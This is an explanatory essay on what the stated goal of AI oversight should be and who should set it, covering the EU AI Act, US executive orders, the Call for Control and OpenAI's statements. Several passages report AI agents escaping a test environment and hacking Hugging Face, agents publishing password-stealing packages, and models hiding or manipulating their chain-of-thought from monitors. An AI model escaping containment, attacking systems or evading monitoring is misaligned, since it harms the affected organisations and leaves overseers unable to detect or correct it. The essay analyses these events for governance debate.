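# What the stated goal of AI oversight should be and who should set it

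## What a stated goal is and what it does

In AI oversight, public or other outside bodies, such as regulators, ministries, courts and international organisations, supervise how artificial intelligence is developed and released. Governments that set up this oversight usually include a sentence near the top of the law or order saying what the oversight is for, which is the stated goal. The part of a law or treaty that contains the stated goal is called the purpose clause, and lawyers use it as a guide to interpreting the rest.

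The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that applies in all member states, is meant to make the EU's internal market work better, encourage people to adopt AI that is "human-centric and trustworthy", give health, safety and fundamental rights "a high level of protection", and support innovation (European Commission, *Article 1*). The American goal is blunter. Executive Order 14179, which President Donald Trump signed in January 2025, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025).

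The two goals overlap more than their tone suggests, since both include economic growth. But they differ in a way that better drafting would not fix, because every country can have a high level of protection at the same time, while only one can be dominant. An official deciding whether to release a useful model now or hold it back for three months of checks for discrimination would also find some support for waiting in the European text and very little in the American one.

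Both statements have also lasted. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU left the purpose sentence unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. In the United States, the word "dominance" appeared again in an order of December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in another of June 2026. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2026) observes that people in this field agree on general goals, such as the need to "balance" innovation and social protection, but disagree strongly about the elements that matter. A purpose clause is one place where drafters must either favor one side or visibly decline to choose, as the drafters of Article 1 arguably did.

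### Goals, instruments and standards

"Oversight" has a much smaller meaning in EU law as well. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the makers of a high-risk AI system must design it so that a person can watch over it while it runs. That person has to be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This is one person checking one system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use the word in roughly this narrow sense, for establishing whether a system's behaviour still serves the goal that an authorised person or institution gave it. AI oversight in the wide sense is about what companies may build and release, and what they must tell the authorities. (Governance is wider again. Schiff includes voluntary standards, industry norms and even the habits of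 individual people.)

It helps to distinguish the goal of AI oversight from its instruments and standards. The goal is what the oversight is for. An instrument is a tool for reaching that goal, such as licensing, testing before release, or liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes. A standard is a measurable test of whether someone has met a requirement.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains a goal, an instrument and a standard within three pages. The goal is to promote AI innovation and security. The main instrument is a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability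 of their time. The standard is a threshold of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency applies after a classified benchmarking process. Under a further clause, none of this may be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

People often argue about instruments as if they were arguing about goals. Someone who opposes licensing may share its supporters' goal but think liability would achieve it faster. Testing before release can serve almost any goal, depending on what the testers look for. Under the June order, they look for hacking ability, but a government worried about discrimination would run quite different tests on the same model.

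Standards go out of date while the goal stays the same. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and one of its categories of reportable incident starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The legal institute LawAI examines these thresholds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its accompanying recommendations. Anyone with the figures can apply them, but LawAI expects more efficient training to produce models below the compute threshold that outperform today's best. It also points out that a foreign state could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt.

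An acceptable-risk threshold is a standard that states the level of risk above which an activity is not allowed. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so risk could in principle be expressed as a number, but Article 1 specifies only "a high level of protection".

### What the sentence does

A purpose clause can look like decoration. Its most direct legal use is in court, when the words of some other provision are unclear.

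In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Under the AI Act's incident-reporting rule, developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. Did this attack count as one?

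The Act's definition has four branches, and LawAI finds that only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits the attack. In this part of the Act, "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the attack broke none, so the wording alone would not have required a report. But legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific use, and they left it unchanged when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

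The purpose of the reporting duty is to inform regulators about large risks that only the company can see, and a model that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another firm is almost exactly that kind of risk. Under settled EU Court of Justice case law, judges must consider a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording. The Commission's guidelines already count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI concludes that the duty probably covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

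That seems the better reading, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, no court has ruled on the point, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some built to steal passwords. Second, LawAI's argument rests on the purpose of the reporting duty, which is narrow and clear. Article 1 would have helped less, because its goal has four parts and a judge could use them to support several answers. A company that wanted to report less could quote "supporting innovation" from the same sentence in which the regulator found "safety".

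In the United States, a stated goal also makes a grant of power lawful. Only Congress may legislate, so when it gives an agency discretion, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. Judges look for "the general policy" the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. In that case, the policy was to bring communications services to all Americans at reasonable prices, and the boundaries included a duty to consider whether a service is essential, affordable and widely used. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had called the statute's limits "contentless".

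The test is easy to pass. The Court has upheld goals as loose as regulating in the "public interest", according to *Nondelegation Nonrevolution*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. It has struck down statutes for failing the test only twice, both times in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review* notes in its comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). So an instruction to protect the public from dangerous AI would probably survive, but it might not be enough to authorize broad powers. The Court wants more guidance from Congress when a power affects the whole national economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) explains that Congress must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating on "major questions". A power to decide which frontier models may exist sounds like a major question.

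Under the same ruling, private bodies may advise, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses that federal officials must keep the power to decide. An AI company or an expert institute could therefore draft a safety threshold for an agency, but an official would have to adopt it.

Inside government, a stated goal helps determine which existing rules are kept and which are changed or dropped. Executive Order 14179 is a clear example. Section 2 states the order's policy in one sentence about AI dominance. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and identify anything that might be inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and the Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to bring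 two memoranda into line with the policy. If section 2 had stated a different goal, the same review would have rejected different rules.

Finally, a goal gives outsiders something to judge results by. Caputo describes how agencies can drift from their public purpose through capture by the industry they regulate or through internal pressures, while the legislatures and courts that watch them know less about the subject than they do. Li and colleagues prove a version of this problem for machines. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records and only one has strayed from its goal, a monitor that reads only those records cannot identify which one, so it needs an outside reference. The analogy is loose, but it is similarly difficult to judge a regulator from its own annual report.

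In delegation cases, American courts ask whether Congress gave standards that let "the courts and the public" work out whether the agency did as it was told. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, quotes that phrase from the 2025 ruling. How easily they can tell depends on the goal. It is hard to know what would count as failing to "sustain dominance", short of another country plainly overtaking the United States. Schiff notes that narrow aims are easier to measure and enforce but miss harms that no single product or company causes.

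### Who can state a goal

Quite a few bodies can, and the same words bind very different people depending on who issues them.

- A legislature does it by statute. The AI Act binds companies and member states, courts apply it, and only new legislation can change Article 1.
- A president or government does it by order. Executive Order 14179 binds federal officials and creates no right that anyone else can enforce in court. The next president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's.
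- An agency does it in guidelines. The Commission's guidelines on AI models do not bind companies or judges. But the Commission is the only enforcer of those rules and has announced that it will follow its own reading, which makes them weightier than they look.
- A company can do it alone or in a joint pledge, and technology executives signed an accord of their own in September 2026, as reported by Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Unless a law or contract takes up the pledge, keeping it is up to the company.
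- A group of states can do it by treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, or in a summit declaration, which legally binds nobody.
- A United Nations body can do it by resolution. Those of the General Assembly are recommendations on a matter like this. The Security Council can bind members, subject to the veto of any of its five permanent ones.

An order can also change the vocabulary. Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. So a recent US document about promoting "super intelligence" may not be about superintelligence in the usual sense. *Trump's superintelligence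 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that one of the initiatives under that name is a competition for children.

### The questions in dispute

A law can name several goals, and it can give one body a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it, but officials then have to decide which goal comes first, a choice the legislators avoided. Who should set the goal is a question of legitimacy, the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept even when they disagree. Countries would also need a way to agree on the goal, which takes a shared vocabulary and verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping its side of the agreement.

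Four goals have serious support. The first is to keep advanced AI under human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or reverse what AI systems do, for instance because of misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The second is to protect people from harm by AI in use, including unfair decisions, unsafe products and misuse, which means people using AI to do deliberate damage, such as cyberattacks. The third is to promote growth and national advantage, with oversight that helps a country's own industry lead and otherwise stays out of its way. The fourth is fair access, so that countries that build no frontier models still share in the benefits and have a say in the rules.

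## The case for human control of advanced AI as the goal

People who put human control first usually want the other goals too, but think that losing control would put all of them out of reach. A government that gets its rules on hiring software wrong can rewrite them next year, but it may not be able to fix any of its mistakes if it can no longer stop or correct its most capable AI systems. The argument for putting control first has four premises and a conclusion.

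1. AI systems are becoming able to act on their own at or above the level of human experts.
2. Developers cannot yet guarantee what such systems will do.
3. Nobody could undo some of the resulting failures.
4. Competition stops any one developer from slowing down alone.
5. So oversight should first secure human control and prevent catastrophe.

### The premises

Some of the frankest support for human control comes from people who build AI systems. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that models now operate computers, collaborate with each other and carry out research projects, and he expects them to drive more and more of their own development. He adds that an AI only has to surpass people at enough things to be very dangerous, so the case for human control does not depend on superintelligence.

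Pachocki's argument about guarantees starts from the premise that developers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimisation step using a vast amount of computing power and get a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. They have two main ways to give it decent aims. The first is to reward it during training for acting on a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it relies on the model applying those principles in situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but still broke into systems. The second is to try to have the model pick up good behaviour from the text it learns from, but enough later training on very hard tasks can teach it to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they justify whatever reaches the goal.

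Developers therefore need a way to check. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company tries not to train on that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing out their reasoning.

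He thinks the monitoring problems may be fixable, and he describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as much better aligned than the model before it. But he claims that progress on alignment may not keep ahead of capability, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The admission is awkward for his employer, which makes it somewhat more credible, but it rests largely on internal results that outsiders cannot inspect.

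The case for human control depends most on the premise that some failures would be irreversible. Regulators of cars, drugs and aircraft have learned a great deal from accidents, but that method fails if the first serious accident leaves no chance to recover. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that an irreversible decision can be controlled only before the point of no return. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how control could also be lost more slowly, without any machine rebelling, if an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

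This premise also has the least direct evidence, because the companies did stop the agent incidents of 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose brief Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, concluded that stopping one incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. That is correct, but it does not show that people will lose control.

The premise about competition, as people usually put it, is too strong, because OpenAI did slow down alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company halted work on its strongest models in September, after an agent had broken out of its test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". *Who Can Say No?* makes the more careful claim that each company can slow its own pace but none can slow the others. A laboratory that pauses while its rivals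 continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same problem between countries, citing Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

If all four premises hold, somebody outside the companies has to act. Putting control *first* requires a further assumption, that people who stay in control can repair other mistakes later. This is plausible but has a complication (see "Whose control?" below). The four premises also cover only the most capable systems. They give no reason to put loss of control at the top of a law on credit scoring, so a purpose clause based on them would suit a law on frontier models better than a general law like the AI Act.

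### Who holds the view, and in what words

On September 21, 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an appeal that President Alexander Stubb launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The leaders who signed it write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

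News reports put the number of signatories to the appeal at 21 or 22, depending on what they count. The Finnish list and the Finnish-language press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), both give 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later the Dutch government released the text, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Presumably one more country had joined, since the appeal was still open for signature. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI to control, had not signed, and neither had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

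To explain the idea, Støre told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. Digi.no published the interview as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Besides control, the leaders behind the Call want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and they want AI to comply with international law.

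In the United States, the main sponsors of state frontier AI laws gave a similar warning in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026, New York State Assembly website). They said that if researchers cannot reliably keep models from "going rogue", much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-chairs the UN panel, is probably the best-known scientist arguing for human control. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution and say they are locked in a race. He named three threats, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

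Only the last of these is a failure of control in the sense used above. In the other two, the problem is the user, and the AI may do exactly what that user wants. A perfectly obedient system could even make both worse. So Bengio's goal has to be wider than obedience. In an interview published as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he asked for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards as well as guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

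In OpenAI's statement of November 30, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They propose two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and anyone should have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before passing a capability threshold.

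Part of their argument is that control differs from alignment, though people often confuse the two. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is right, a limit would still be needed after researchers had solved alignment, because people would depend on the goodwill of a system that nobody could correct.

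The measurement is weaker. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a model that gives the actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and lower is better. Perplexity can rank models tested on the same text, but it does not in itself show how far a model is ahead of people, which is what the limit is supposed to be about. OpenAI's proposal for the first threshold seems more relevant, since it would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Going by Pachocki's account of monitoring, that threshold may be close.

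As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to show safeguards before each step would constrain companies if someone independent enforced it, but he has a point until someone does.

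### Safeguards, slowdown or prohibition

People who agree that control should be the goal disagree about what it requires now. The mildest position is to keep developing AI with safeguards. In the Call for Control, for example, the leaders ask for testing, evaluation and shared standards but do not ask anyone to stop. Most of OpenAI's statement takes the same position, since Altman and Brockman consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

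Others want development to slow down, or at least want the means to slow it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement on automated AI research in July 2026. They feared that capabilities could race beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development (Fortune, 2026), but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Pachocki goes further and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared safety bars exist.

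Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish two numbers for every new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. They call the comparison only a warning light, because the length of a review does not show how good it was. It matters more whether a laboratory has "review debt", meaning that it has started on the next model before dealing with the open findings from the last one. The proposal does not ask anyone to slow down, but it gives people who want a slowdown better evidence of when one is needed than a general feeling that things are moving too fast.

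The third version is to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development, and more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators from several parties support the campaign, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, is more pessimistic. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods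 would kill everyone.

OpenAI's thresholds and a conditional prohibition both bar further development until a condition is met, but they differ in where the line is and who has to be convinced. The signatories of the 2025 statement put the line before superintelligence and want scientists and the public to agree before anyone crosses it. OpenAI has left open where its line is and refers to "sufficient" safeguards without saying who decides what is sufficient.

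A similar but looser proposal preceded the prohibition. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, partly because many experts expected meaningful human control to become harder. Transformer covered the call in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. A red line forbids particular uses or behaviours, and one can support several of them without wanting to stop the development of superintelligence.

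Pachocki wants more caution, but he gives two arguments against stopping. The strongest reason he sees to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and defend against rogue agents and AI-enabled weapons. He also observes that safety research has usually advanced together with capability. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible once there were reasoning models to monitor. Supporters of a prohibition can reply that when a failure may be permanent, people should not rely on a method that needs the dangerous system in order to make it safe.

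Much of the disagreement between the three camps is therefore about whether researchers can fix control problems as they go. People will want safeguards if they expect each generation of models to reveal its faults in a mild form first, and a prohibition if they expect the decisive fault to appear only once the system is too capable to correct. More testing of today's models will do little to reassure the second group.

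### What counts as control

All of these positions depend on the word "control", which few of their holders define. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a demanding definition. They say control exists only if someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse course, and would personally face consequences for failing to act. That person must be able to step in while it can still change the outcome. The power to warn, audit or publish a report does not count as control.

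They also distinguish technical control (whether a system can be monitored and stopped) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). The "stop" button in Article 14 of the AI Act provides technical control, but it is useless if the operator will lose their job for pressing it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between being able to intervene and having a competent authority intervene for good, informed reasons. It applies this distinction to creative work with AI, which suggests that the distinction is not specific to catastrophes.

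The Call for Control does only moderately well on this test. Shared incident reports and evaluators with proper access would help people detect problems, and independent evaluation would give them a basis for a challenge. But the leaders do not say who could stop a model that fails its mandatory test. The institution they imagine would convene states when AI crosses a threshold, which falls short of a power to stop anything. The Call contains nothing about reversal.

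Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as a claim rather than a fact. Unlike most laboratories, OpenAI can point to an actual stop, its pause in September, but the company paused itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no laboratory had yet described who *outside* it could stop anything, and OpenAI's later statement doesn't either.

Detection can be slow. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. For about two months, people had the authority to stop the agents but did not know they needed to.

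Powers on paper are not enough either. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and years of concerns about it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. The authors take this as a reason to ask for evidence that someone has exercised a power. (Three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, as they disclose.)

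The definition's weakness, which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assumes the technical half works. A named person cannot stop what they cannot see, and if a system acts faster than people can respond, their only real decision is whether to let it run in the first place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a looser form of control, in which a person need not approve every action. Narrow permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed shutdowns can provide much of the control, which is then a property of the whole arrangement. This is probably the more useful idea for lawmakers, since nobody can personally approve what thousands of agents do in an afternoon. But it makes it harder to say who answers for a failure, and Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted a named person so that this would be clear.

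### Whose control?

Suppose one company has a superintelligence that does exactly what the company wants. The company's staff can detect faults, argue about them, and shut the system down. The system is under human direction, oversight and control, but the rest of humanity may have less say over its own future than before. A government could be in the same position. The usual wording of the goal does not exclude either case.

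Philosophers ran into this problem while working on "meaningful human control". They hold that a system must *track* the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Somebody must also understand the system well enough to bear moral responsibility for what it does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this leaves open which reasons of which people should count. It answers that they must be good reasons, so a system that responds only to whatever motivates its owner is not under meaningful control. This rules out the tyrant in principle, but somebody still has to judge which reasons are good, and a tyrant will have their own view of which ones are.

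Among supporters of the goal, Bengio responds by treating concentration of power as a danger in its own right, alongside loss of control, so that solving one does not excuse neglecting the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who also support the goal, would make outside checks part of control itself, by asking who outside an organisation checks its decisions and what they can do when they disagree. This works fairly well for companies but less well for governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that armed forces and intelligence services will probably publish the least about their systems, which are also the ones most likely to do permanent damage. They propose that legislatures attach the same questions to budget approval, which assumes that the legislature has the power to refuse a budget.

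OpenAI's reply is to spread power out. In *Our principles*, Altman prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. *Introducing AI Futures* aims for a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, but it also rejects a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands. These two aims are in tension, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, favours openness. According to Xinhua, he told the Security Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wants more open-source AI, although open weights are the standard example of a release that nobody can take back.

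Control of advanced AI by the wrong people might be as hard to undo as a machine out of control. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Pachocki expects that a few people with a large computer will soon be able to do what used to take thousands of experts, which could leave a regime no longer needing that cooperation. This weakens the reply that control by the wrong people is the lesser evil because bad rulers eventually fall and a runaway superintelligence would not. Anyone who puts control first because some failures are permanent therefore has the same reason to care who holds it, and a purpose clause on this model would need to require control by people who answer to the public.

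It is much harder to say how the public would exercise that control. OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026 the company again left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and again did not say who would check that the laboratories followed that decision.

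## The case for protecting people from harm by AI in use

An AI system can hurt people even while humans remain in control of it. A program that ranks job applicants can mark women down for years without its owner noticing, even though the owner could switch it off at any moment. People who give priority to preventing this kind of harm want oversight to protect those whom AI already affects in hiring, credit, policing, health care and public debate, most of whom never chose to deal with it.

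Their best argument is that these harms have victims whom a regulator can find. An investigator can run two thousand invented CVs through a hiring tool and see which ones it rejects, and if the tool is unfair, its maker can usually change it. Biased software also does more harm than a biased manager at one firm, because a hundred firms may buy it and all turn down the same person. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

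Some people also think that fear of future AI crowds these problems out. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the debate about once a year since an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023. One of the triggers in September 2026 was the Hugging Face attack, which fits the argument poorly because it was a real attack on a company. But Sinha has a point about attention. If a legislature passes only one AI bill in a year and devotes it to rogue agents, it will not address credit scoring that year.

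Supporters of this goal disagree about what protection means. Some mean legal rights, some want technology to serve a fuller idea of human flourishing, and some want a society that can absorb harm and recover from it.

### Fundamental rights in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt to protect people through law, although its purpose clause starts with the internal market. This is partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and for AI it relies mainly on a treaty article about harmonising national rules for the single market. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) adds a historical reason, which is that the drafters began with a product-safety law and blended in fundamental rights at the European Parliament's insistence, against pressure from the European Commission. This explains why the Act, somewhat oddly, protects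 an applicant's right to fair treatment mostly by requiring manufacturers to manage data and keep records.

The rights in question are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They include democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, according to the full wording of Article 1 of the AI Act published by the European Commission.

To turn these aims into rules, the drafters sorted AI systems by what people use them for and attached heavier duties to riskier uses.

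| Tier | Example | What the Act requires | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, some kinds of manipulation | Nobody may sell or use it | Fundamental rights |
| High-risk because of its use | Ranking job applicants, credit scoring, policing | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale | Fundamental rights |
| High-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product | AI in some medical devices | The same duties, alongside the product's existing safety rules | Health and safety |
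| Limited risk | Chatbots | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Trust, and so uptake |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing new | Innovation |

The Act does not pair aims with tiers, and several aims overlap in the high-risk rows. The internal market aim applies throughout, because a company that meets one set of rules can sell in every member state. Still, the tiers show that the drafters handled a purpose clause with competing aims by ranking those aims separately for each use. They put rights above any commercial interest for social scoring, put innovation first for spam filters, and let makers of hiring software sell it if they take precautions first.

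### The delay to the high-risk rules

The European Union's precautions for hiring software were due to become compulsory on August 2, 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the start of the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

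The legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would check compliance. The legislators argued that starting on time would have raised costs and put the effective application of the rules at risk. They also wrote that they were making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" that the Act seeks. On this account, the delay serves the Act's purpose, because a duty doesn't protect people if companies can't follow it and authorities can't enforce it.

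Someone denied a loan by a program in 2027 could reply that for sixteen months the high level of protection in Article 1 has no practical effect. The harm may also continue after the delay ends. If a maker has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A longer delay therefore exempts more systems and gives makers a reason to release them just before the deadline.

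I don't think the two sides' positions are equally strong.

The legislators make a good case that the rules were not ready, but the claim that protection stays the same is hard to reconcile with the exemption for systems already on sale.

The rest of the Omnibus strengthens some protections and weakens others. The legislators banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and described the ban as pursuing the Act's objectives. They also let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support that understanding. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not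 count as fulfilling a safety function.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) has a much simpler purpose clause. This treaty, written by a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is meant to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life "are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The clause does not mention markets or innovation. States that join must also protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, which few AI rules cover so directly.

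The Council of Europe (2024) stresses in its explanatory report that the convention creates no new human rights. The convention applies existing rights to areas such as welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, asylum and policing, and a state may do this by keeping laws it already has. A country with good discrimination law might therefore change very little.

The convention's purpose is clear, but its coverage has large gaps. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and states need not apply it to protecting their national security.

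The treaty is also not in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on May 15. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the Council of Europe's own member states. The EU is not a member, so at least three members still have to ratify.

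When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. The AI Act duties it postponed two months later are therefore part of how it plans to keep that commitment.

### Dangers that arise before anyone uses the system

The main objection to the rights approach is that rules about particular uses miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues observe in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024) that the EU chose to regulate use cases and leave the basic technologies "fundamentally unregulated". The new ban on sexual images follows the same approach. It forbids selling a system that is made to produce such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards, but the legislators made clear that developers may still build the underlying capability.

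Regulating AI by its use works for image generators, which hurt people only once somebody uses them, but less well for a model that can break into other companies' computers during a test. The Hugging Face attack involved no customer and no use that a regulator could classify.

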